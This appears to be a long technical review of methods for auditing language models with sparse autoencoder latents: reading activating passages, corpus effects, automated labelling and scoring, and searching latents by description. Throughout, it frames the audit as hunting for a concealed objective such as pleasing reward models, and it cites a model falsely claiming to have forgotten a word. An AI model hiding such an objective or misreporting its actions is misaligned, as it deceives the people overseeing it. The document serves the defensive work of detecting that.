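The random sample describes the latent's typical firing, but almost all of its activations are weak, and weak activations usually have less effect on the model's output. If each firing is weighted by its strength, using the midpoint of its interval, text about reward models accounts for about 8% of the total. Sampling equally from each interval overstates that share, but it shows the auditor how the subject changes with strength, which the other two samples do not.

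The auditor should then check how strongly the latent fired in the suspicious conversation, because reading only the top ten passages won't distinguish a good lead from a weak one. If the latent fired at 9 on the chocolate recipe, the lead is good, since every passage in the corpus with a similar activation is about reward models. At an activation of 1.5, 99% of similar passages are about something else.

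Reading more widely can make the interpretation too vague to use. When Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe latents, descriptions based on the most strongly activating passages were concise but didn't cover the weaker ones, while descriptions based on samples from every decile of activation strength were sometimes too broad to be useful. A human auditor can at least write two descriptions, one for strong activations and one for weak.

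### How well passages fit at different strengths

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how well the interpretations of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fitted passages that activated them at different strengths. They drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training text for each of four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated the fit for each activation from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the interpretation was irrelevant to the whole passage, a 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to a distant part, a 2 that it loosely fitted the highlighted text or fitted something nearby, and a 3 that it cleanly identified the highlighted text.

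The strong activations all fitted the interpretations well, and the fit worsened as the activations weakened. Passages that activated a latent weakly were often still related to its concept. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, that the SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, and that their interpretations may be slightly off. They were not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

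The ratings were good evidence that a large model has some latents that represent what their most strongly activating passages suggest. But the team had picked the four latents because they were easy to interpret, so an auditor can't infer from the ratings that the same holds for a latent found by ranking.

Later work has been less reassuring about typical latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the passages that activate a latent most strongly often look clean, while weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the Claude results with public SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. They found interpretable latents, but some latents fired in unexpected places, and they struggled to distinguish latents with similar themes. An auditor with three latents that all seem to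 concern deception may not be able to say how they differ.

The 2024 ratings also covered only text on which the latents fired, so they could not show how often a latent fails to fire on text that fits its interpretation. In a small check by Templeton and colleagues, the bridge latent fired strongly on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but they had no method that worked at scale.

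Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They applied this test to a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures. People who compared passages without knowing their origin rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

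One known cause is that a more specific latent can fire in place of a general one. A latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra because the dictionary has a separate latent for algebra. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity in the team's tests. So if an auditor finds that a latent for pleasing reward models does not fire on a suspicious reply, the reply may still be an attempt to please one.

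### Different corpora, different meanings

All of these studies take the reference corpus as given. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the results can depend on it. The team tried to interpret individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

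In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A reader who saw only one of these corpora would probably have been confident about what the neuron responds to, but the answer would have been different for each corpus.

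Neuron 221 was typical. Across four corpora, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly selected sentences, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences. However, the annotators also saw patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody would expect to have a meaning of their own.

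Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest in almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each corpus occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between corpora. Annotators also contribute to the problem, because some saw patterns far more readily than others. The team found some directions that kept their meaning in all four corpora, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora.

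SAE latents should be less prone to this than neurons, because training pushes each one to fire rarely. But it can still happen. Latent 30277 activates most on technical text in ordinary chats and on reward-model biases in the training documents. A clean theme can also come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their model with randomly shuffled weights, and many of its latents still fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature".

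### When the model was fine-tuned on unusual text

The corpus matters most when the audited model has learned from text unlike the corpus. Public pages showing a latent's top examples usually come from running general text through the original model. If developers then fine-tune the model on synthetic documents about reward-model biases, those documents will not appear on any page, even if they strongly activate a latent. The auditor will see only other text that activates the latent and may reasonably dismiss the latent.

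Even the gap between web text and chats can have this effect. Templeton and colleagues took their example passages from the Pile and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and they caution that neither includes the chats on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude. Latents that specialise in the assistant's behaviour may therefore look like something else. Goodfire, by contrast, trained its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B purely on chat data. The Neuronpedia pages described above use web text for Gemma 2 and chats for Gemma 3, so auditors who compare pages across models should first check which kind of text each page uses.

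A latent can also appear dead because of the text chosen to test it. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens from RedPajama, a collection of web text, through Gemma 2 9B with an SAE of 131,000 latents. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired. This fell to 1% with the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, and to 5% with RedPajama passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256. A general corpus could easily miss a latent for a rare hidden objective.

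An auditor can build new pages of top-activating text by running the audited model over a corpus. A single run records the activations of every latent, so building pages for the whole shortlist takes little more computation than building one. The corpus could sensibly include web text, ordinary chats, the model's own replies and, if the auditor has it, the fine-tuning data. An outsider without that data must rely more on the model's replies, which may reveal little if the model conceals its objective well. Running the original model on the same text would also show whether fine-tuning has changed what activates a latent.

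Auditors should keep a separate list of top passages for each corpus. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, they found that in 62% of cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other. In those cases, a merged top ten would have left out the second corpus and its pattern.

### Reading passages or trusting the label

Reading these passages takes much longer than reading a label. Paulo and colleagues show their labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, or about 1,000 words. A person would need at least four minutes to read that much, but could read a short label in about three seconds. The table applies these figures to a shortlist and to the Goodfire dictionary, excluding time spent thinking.

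| Task | 20 latents | Whole Goodfire dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the labels | 1 minute | About 50 hours |
| Reading 40 passages each | 80 minutes | About 4,400 hours |

Labels are the only practical way to survey a whole dictionary, but for a shortlist they save only about an hour compared with reading the passages. A label doesn't show how the subject changes with activation strength, which token the latent fires on or which corpus the passages came from. It can also reflect the bias of the strongest examples. One of the labelling methods on Neuronpedia uses only the 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the ten most promoted tokens.

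Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the automatic labels of 50 latents with their own reading and found fault with 19. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u".

Passages show when a latent fires but not what the model does with it. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that interpreting latents from their activations assumes every latent has a meaning, when some may be better understood by their role in the model's computation. An auditor who finds no theme after reading passages from across a latent's activation range and from several corpora should therefore steer the model with the latent before ruling it out.

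## Writing labels automatically and testing them

To label a dictionary, developers have a language model read passages that activate each latent and describe what they share. They then score each description by how well it predicts where the latent activates in other text. By the usual scores, language models write labels about as well as people do, and cheaply enough to cover a whole dictionary. But these scores barely drop when a label is far too broad, which is a serious weakness for an auditor looking for one specific latent.

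### From GPT-2 neurons to SAE latents

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills's team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the 20 passages that activated it most, with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. A separate instance of GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on evaluation text.

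The team labelled all 307,200 neurons in this way. According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction, but the vast majority scored poorly, partly because of the neurons themselves. Labels in layer 10 averaged 0.147, but the average rose to 0.718 when the team searched that layer for directions that were easier to describe. The search inflated this result by optimising the score directly, but the increase still suggested that the method would work better on units with a single meaning.

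Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE latents and released it as a software library called Delphi, now the standard tool. For each latent, Delphi draws passages from a reference corpus, usually from across the latent's activation range. It puts double angle brackets around the tokens that activate the latent and lists their activations after the passage. It then asks Llama 3.1 70B to describe concisely what the marked text has in common. The prompt includes a few solved examples, such as one where the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

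The prompt also tells the model that it needn't mention uninformative examples and shouldn't list several possible interpretations. This keeps labels readable but doesn't suit polysemantic latents. If 35 of a latent's 40 passages are about chemistry and five are about machine learning, the label will probably mention only chemistry. Latent 30277 from the open replication has roughly this mix of topics on ordinary chats.

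Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, have Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label each latent in at most 20 words, using ten snippets that include some on which the latent doesn't fire. They drop every latent whose label scores below a threshold. This makes sense for a detector that has to explain its decisions, but an auditor who did the same might discard the latent for a hidden objective because it was hard to describe. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write labels without using passages. They insert a latent's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it. Writing a label this way doesn't require a reference corpus, but the auditor still needs text to check it.

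### Four ways to score a label

Bills and colleagues used simulation scoring. A language model reads the label and predicts the latent's activation at each token of some passages. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$ and $s_t$ the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

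If a latent's true activations on five tokens are 0, 4, 6, 0 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 5, 5, 0 and 0, the score is 0.97. Simulation tests whether the label predicts which tokens activate the latent and how strongly. It is slow because the model must predict an activation for every token. Researchers usually run it on a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

Detection scoring is simpler. The model reads the label and a few whole passages, and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the latent. A common summary is the balanced accuracy:

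$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating passages judged correctly} + \text{share of other passages judged correctly})$$

Random guessing scores 50%. Detection tests whether the label identifies the right kind of text, but not whether it identifies the right words in it.

In fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked, sometimes the wrong ones, and judges whether the marks fit the label. This tests the words more than the context, so fuzzing and detection scores can differ. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb, but most passages contain linking verbs, so the label didn't help it pick out the passages that activate the latent. Another latent, for web addresses that contain a query,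 scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scoring model could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which part of it the latent fires on.

Intervention scoring tests the latent's effect on the model's output. Researchers steer the model with the latent while it writes, and a second model judges how well the label $z$ fits the result, compared with text written without steering:

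$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $p(z \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the second model assigns to the label after reading the text. If it assigns "reputation" a probability of 2% after the steered text and 0.1% after the ordinary text, the pair contributes $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. The researchers compare latents at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering makes any model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to describe. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. An auditor who gets a poor label for a latent can therefore try a label based on what the latent makes the model write.

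None of the other three scores provides evidence about causes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL neurons with high simulation scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the label implied. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output.

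### What labelling costs

EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) attributes a roughly 150-fold reduction in cost to detection scoring and open-source models.

The low estimates appear to cover testing each latent on only about five passages. Paulo and colleagues give prices for a test on 100 passages. The table applies their prices for Llama 70B to the 65,536 latents in the Goodfire dictionary.

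| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing every label | $13 |
| Detection | $390 |
| Fuzzing | $440 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $2,400 |
| Simulation, token by token | $12,300 |

Writing labels is cheap enough that auditors can relabel a whole dictionary using passages run through the audited model, instead of relying on labels for the original version. Running the corpus through a 70-billion-parameter model would probably cost more than writing the labels. Testing the labels thoroughly costs about 30 times as much as writing them, even with detection, which may be why many tests are small.

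### How a high score can hide a broad label

Suppose a latent fires only on text about reward models, and its label is "machine learning text". The label fits every passage that activates the latent, but it also fits many that don't.

Suppose a latent activates on one area of machine learning, but its label is just "machine learning", a topic that makes up 1% of the corpus. A researcher scores the label by detection, using 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. The scoring model marks all 50 activating passages as matches. It also marks 0.5 of the 50 random passages as matches on average, so it classifies 99% of them correctly, and the label's expected score is 99.5%. The researcher then replaces the random passages with 50 about other areas of machine learning, such as image recognition. The model marks all of these as matches too, and the score falls to 50%,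 no better than guessing.

The table adds a label that fits the latent exactly and one that is too narrow, covering only five of the 50 activating passages.

| Label | Activating passages judged correctly | Score against random text | Score against other machine learning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning text | 100% | 99.5% | 50% |
| Text about reward models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward models that favour chocolate | 10% | 55% | 55% |

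Against random text, the broad label loses half a percentage point and the narrow one loses 45 percentage points. Tuning a labelling method to raise this score therefore tends to produce broad labels.

Using more random passages doesn't help much. If a share $p$ of the corpus would expose the label as too broad, the chance that $n$ random passages include at least one of these is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

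When $p$ is 1%, this is 5% for five passages and about 40% for 50. Even then, a single mistake among 50 passages lowers the label's score by only one percentage point.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best-scoring GPT-2 XL labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and used this argument to explain the results. For each label, they had a language model write sentences containing what the label describes. The neurons fired on only 64% of these sentences, and the labels covered only half of the text on which the neurons did fire. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". Among the 300, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate, although the scores were all so high that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

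Labels are still usually tested against random text. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each label on four activating passages and ten random ones. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automated labelling, also uses random non-activating text. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead using passages that activate latents with similar directions, since these passages should be about closely related subjects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, adding up to 50 passages per latent that activate a similar latent but not the one being tested. Auditors can do the same for a shortlist of latents with little extra work.

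Auditors can also have a language model write new text from the label and check whether the latent fires. Given "machine learning text", the model would write mostly about topics other than reward models, and the latent would not fire. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for GPT-2 latents and found that a significant fraction produced no text that activated the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions but that never fired on text written from that label. A failure to fire doesn't prove that the label is too broad, because the writing model may have misunderstood the label, but it is a reason for the auditor to recheck the passages.

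A label can also be accurate but fail to distinguish a latent from other latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even a latent with a single clear meaning can share its label with many others, and argues that a label is only as good as its ability to tell latents apart. By this standard, if 40 other latents shared the label "machine learning text", it would be a poor label even for a latent that fires on all machine learning text.

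### How much the score depends on the test

Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Average scores hardly moved. But when the team drew a different random set of activating passages, the ten latents with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, and the overlap was no better for simulation scores. Rewording a label without changing its meaning had little effect on its detection score but changed its fuzzing score considerably, and the team advise against relying on fuzzing alone. This is surprising because Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of labels. It is sensible to score a shortlisted latent several times,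 on different passages and by more than one method, before dropping it for a low score.

It is also hard to know what counts as a good score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cropped the activating passages to 17 tokens around the peak activation, so in 91% of them the latent fired most strongly on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. When Chen placed the incorrect marks at random instead, the rule still reached 88%.

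The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. In the few cases where the marked token and the right answer disagreed, they rarely followed the mark. The scores may therefore be valid, but 84% is weaker evidence for the labels when a rule can pass the test without them. Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the label, and checking that the score falls sharply when labels are shuffled between latents.

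### Agents that test and revise labels

Delphi writes a label once and then scores it. Several teams have built agents that test a first label and revise it, as a researcher normally would. Bills and colleagues had already found that labels improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the label using the neuron's activations on them.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) use OpenAI's GPT-5 to write and test labels in *SAGE*. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a latent most and proposes four labels. It then writes text that should activate the latent if a label is right, runs the text through the audited model and reads the activations. Depending on the result, it accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or writes different text to find out why the prediction failed. If it accepts several labels that don't overlap, it reports them all, so the description of a polysemantic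 latent can include more than one meaning.

The team tested 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. On average, 30% of the texts written from Neuronpedia's labels activated the latent to at least half its maximum, compared with 59% for SAGE's labels. The average simulation score rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is partly explained by SAGE's method, since its agent also writes text and checks the activations while revising labels. But the revisions do correct labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was contractions that end in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't".

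*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests several candidate labels for the same latent. For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 closely matched texts that shouldn't. The close matching makes this a much harder test than a comparison with random text. The agent ranks the labels on seven measures, revises them up to four times, and flags the latent as polysemantic if two different labels do about equally well. In one case, it started with a label about technology and troubleshooting and found that the latent responds to informal French.

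In the reported results, a revised label beat the original for 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are less convincing evidence for revision than the individual corrections, because each original competed against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that rate, and with GPT-4o mini the original won more often than the 20% expected by chance.

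Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the faults they had found in Delphi's labels. It can sample passages at different activation strengths, write test sentences, steer the model and score its own labels. They compared labels from the agent, Delphi and human interpretability researchers for the same 27 latents in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers could use Neuronpedia's tools for testing text and steering. The embedding score in the table uses a text-comparison model to measure how similar in meaning a label is to the activating passages.

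| Label writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the results as 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages. The humans' comparable average is 68%, which is still last by a wide margin, and they wrote the best label for only one latent in 27.

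The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. At that rate, labeling a shortlist of 20 would cost $8 to $34, but labeling the whole Goodfire dictionary would cost $26,000 to $111,000. The agent also put much of its effort into raising the score. On one latent, it tested four theories, then reworded its label 45 times without investigating further, which raised the score by 2%.

### Whether the labels or the latents limit the scores

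Delphi and the agent scored similarly, and the humans did not beat them. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit how well any label can score. If a latent responds to many unrelated things, no short label will predict it well. Their results fit this explanation to some extent. The best label averaged 92% for the five latents that fire mainly on a single token and 77% for the five whose activations are most spread out.

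Paulo and colleagues' results also suggest that better label writers won't raise the scores much. Llama 70B's labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, and labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human both had 0.75. Showing Llama 60 passages instead of 40 didn't help, nor did asking it to reason step by step. The choice of units to label mattered more. With the same label writer, latents from a dictionary of 131,000 scored 0.76, latents from one of 16,000 scored 0.73, and neurons scored 0.62 at best.

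The human experts' labels scored much lower than Delphi's on the same latents, which a ceiling in the latents doesn't explain. The test is the likelier reason. Delphi's label for one latent was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human label added that the latent also fires on "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. For another latent, the humans wrote that it anticipates a word related to applications, which describes its effect on the output. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's described the input and scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better by their own criteria, and think the qualifications cause the scoring model to make mistakes.

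The ceiling is therefore partly due to the scoring, which can miss improvements in labels. SAGE's labels were far better than Neuronpedia's at producing text that activates the latent, although both sets came from GPT-5 and had similar simulation scores. A fairer test would score labels from humans, agents and Delphi against closely related text, where more precise labels should score higher. If the humans still came last, that would be much stronger evidence that the latents themselves limit the scores.

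Since the latents are not the limit, it seems worth putting more work into labels by running an agent on a shortlist. The auditor should judge the agent's labels by how well they fit new test sentences and ignore small differences in score.

### Grouping related labels

The label of a single latent is often too narrow or too dull to suggest what a model is doing. Yan and colleagues, who tracked how a model changed while learning to play Diplomacy, therefore added a second round of labelling, which they call meta-autointerp. They found the latents whose activity changed most during training, then asked a language model to sort those latents' labels into four to eight themes.

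In their prompt, Yan and colleagues require latents that became more active to be grouped separately from those that became less active. Each group needs a name of two to five words, a list of its latents, and a description of three to five sentences that quotes specific words and phrases. The description must be concrete enough for a monitor to tell early transcripts from late ones, which guards against themes like "communication style" that would fit almost anything.

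In the team's test with language-model judges, the descriptions of grouped latents significantly improved accuracy in 90% of cases, twice the share for those of single latents. People benefited less in a study with 25 participants, where some of the latent-based descriptions made their answers worse, possibly because participants saw only three short samples for each.

Grouping latents by their labels could help an auditor when the dictionary splits an objective across several latents. Labels about exam marking, sports judges and ratings of chatbot replies may each look harmless on a shortlist, but together they suggest that the model has an objective related to being scored. However, the language model that sorts the labels may propose a theme where none exists, and mistakes in the labels can lead to mistaken groups. The auditor can check whether the latents in a proposed group fire in the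 same suspicious conversations and stay inactive on control text about the same subjects.

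## Searching latents by description

An auditor who suspects a particular objective can start from the concept and look for latents that match it. In *ESSI*, a paper on image generators, Baker (2026) treats this as separate from labelling, which starts from a latent and looks for a concept. The quickest method is to search the labels, since a computer can compare a query with 60,000 of them in seconds. But this search compares the query only with the labels and doesn't involve the audited model, so the results are only as good as the labels.

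### Matching a query against the labels

A keyword search returns every label that contains a given string. This works for names and technical terms, but it misses labels that express the same idea in other words. An embedding search is more forgiving. It uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The auditor embeds every label once, embeds the query $q$, and ranks each label $l$ by cosine similarity:

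$$\cos(q, l) = \frac{q \cdot l}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert l \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In an invented example, an auditor searches a dictionary of six labels for "deceiving the evaluator". Each vector in the example has three entries, for deceit, assessment and any other subject, whereas real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries that mean little individually. The query's vector is (1, 1, 0).

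| Label | Vector | Contains "deceiv" or "evaluat" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art evaluators deceived by forged paintings | (2, 2, 1) | Yes | 0.94 |
| Giving graders the answer they want to hear | (1, 2, 1) | No | 0.87 |
| Betrayal and deception in fiction | (2, 0, 1) | No | 0.63 |
| Annual reviews of staff performance | (0, 2, 2) | No | 0.50 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | (0, 1, 2) | Yes | 0.32 |
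| Recipes for chocolate desserts | (0, 0, 2) | No | 0 |

The keyword search returns the labels about art and arithmetic, neither of which is useful. It also misses "deception", because the "p" breaks the match. The embedding search ranks the label about graders second, although that label shares no important word with the query. The label about forged paintings still comes first, because its wording is closest to the query. The auditor therefore reads the passages for the top few matches and can rule out the art latent at once. If the passages for the second latent fit its label, the auditor then checks whether that latent fires in the suspicious conversations.

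In a real dictionary, the right label may be much further down the search results. The search function in Goodfire's programming tools, documented in *Accessing Features*, returns ten latents by default, or about one in 6,000 of the labels for Llama 3.3 70B. Requesting more results and trying several wordings is safer. Jiang and colleagues have a language model suggest the wordings. Given a request to group news articles by topic, the model proposes phrases such as "sports" and "politics", and the team keeps the 100 latents whose labels are closest to each phrase. For the example above, an auditor could add "flattering a grader", "hiding mistakes from a supervisor" and "behaving well while being watched".

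### Writing a text instead of a query

The reverse approach is to write a text about the suspected concept, run it through the model and see which latents fire. Neuronpedia offers both kinds of search (Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*), and its guide illustrates searching by text with a sentence about the novel *Great Expectations*. Searching by text doesn't use the labels, so it can find a latent whose label is wrong or missing. But it also returns latents for everything else in the text, including the grammar.

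Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on searches of this kind in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the simplest version, they gave the model one short prompt and looked at a single token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents responded to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases that include "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
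- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

All five are relevant, but only one represents the bridge itself, and the auditor needs labels or passages to tell which.

With other prompts, the strongest latents often reflected punctuation, syntax or particular words. The team then wrote several prompts on the same concept and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They dropped any that also fired on negative prompts, which lacked the concept. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the prompts, for example on AIs pretending to be good. They also asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and removed the latents that fired on a similar question about the weather. The topics of the remaining latents included robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring malicious goals from these latents, since a model may use a latent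 about harmful AI simply to explain that it is harmless.

Requiring a latent to fire on every prompt can exclude the right one. If a latent fires on 80% of the texts that fit its concept, and each text is an independent trial, the probability that it fires on all of five prompts is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With ten prompts, it is 0.11. An auditor would do better to require a latent to activate on most of the prompts and be strict only about the negative ones.

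Filtering out common latents can also hide the one an auditor wants. Neuronpedia lets users hide latents that fire on too large a share of all text, which removes much of the noise. But when Lin searched for a latent that responds to words starting with "z", he had to relax this filter, because such a latent fires more often than one for "zebra". He found one, and it fired on all 427 words beginning with "z" in a Scrabble list. The same filter could hide a latent for a broad habit, such as pleasing whoever is grading.

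The text can be an example of the concept as well as a discussion of it, and an example is often more useful in an audit. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it can't. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When the team set it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Someone searching the labels for "lying" would probably not have opened that latent's page.

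An auditor who has found one good latent can also look at its neighbours, the latents whose directions are most similar to its own. This doesn't depend on labels either. Templeton and colleagues found that neighbours usually have related meanings. For example, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away.

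### Retrieving texts by property

Jiang and colleagues provide the most thorough test of description search, though they use SAEs to analyse large collections of text rather than to audit models. They run each document $d$ through a "reader" model, here Llama 3.3 70B with the Goodfire SAE, and record each latent's highest activation on any token, $v_i(d)$. The resulting 65,536 numbers serve as an embedding of the document, with the advantage that each number has a label.

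To find documents with a certain property, such as hedging or flattery, they embed a description of it and retrieve the latents with the most similar labels. A language model can then discard irrelevant latents and put the rest in order. Each document's score is a weighted sum over the selected latents $L$:

$$s(d) = \sum_{i \in L} w_i\, v_i(d)$$

A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the weights $w_i$ are spread. When the temperature is near zero, almost all of the weight is on the best match.

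The team tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 properties per collection, and used a language model to judge which texts had each property. They compared it with ordinary embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen and with a keyword method. The strongest competing method used a language model to write phrases that might occur in a matching text, embedded each phrase with OpenAI's model, and merged the resulting rankings.

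The measure was mean average precision. For each relevant text in a query's ranking, precision is the share of texts up to and including it that are relevant. The query's average precision is the average of these shares. If the only two relevant texts are in positions 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The table gives the mean over all queries.

| Texts | Phrases with OpenAI embeddings | SAE | Both combined |
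|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE was clearly better on three collections, about the same on two and worse on chat prompts. Combining the methods gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces, so the SAE evidently finds texts that the phrases miss.

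The individual queries are more informative for an auditor than the averages. One query was for responses in which the model is stuck in a loop. The plain OpenAI embeddings returned text about memory and repetition, whereas the SAE returned text that repeats itself, because its dictionary has latents for repetitive text. In other cases, matching on labels selected the wrong latent. For responses that are brief, the best match was a latent about instructions requesting brevity, and the SAE scored 0.43 to the competitor's 0.66. For stories with an AI character, the best match was about artificial intelligence as a technology, and the scores were 0.27 and 0.58. Both latents have the right subject, but they respond to requests for the property or discussion of it, not to text that has the property.

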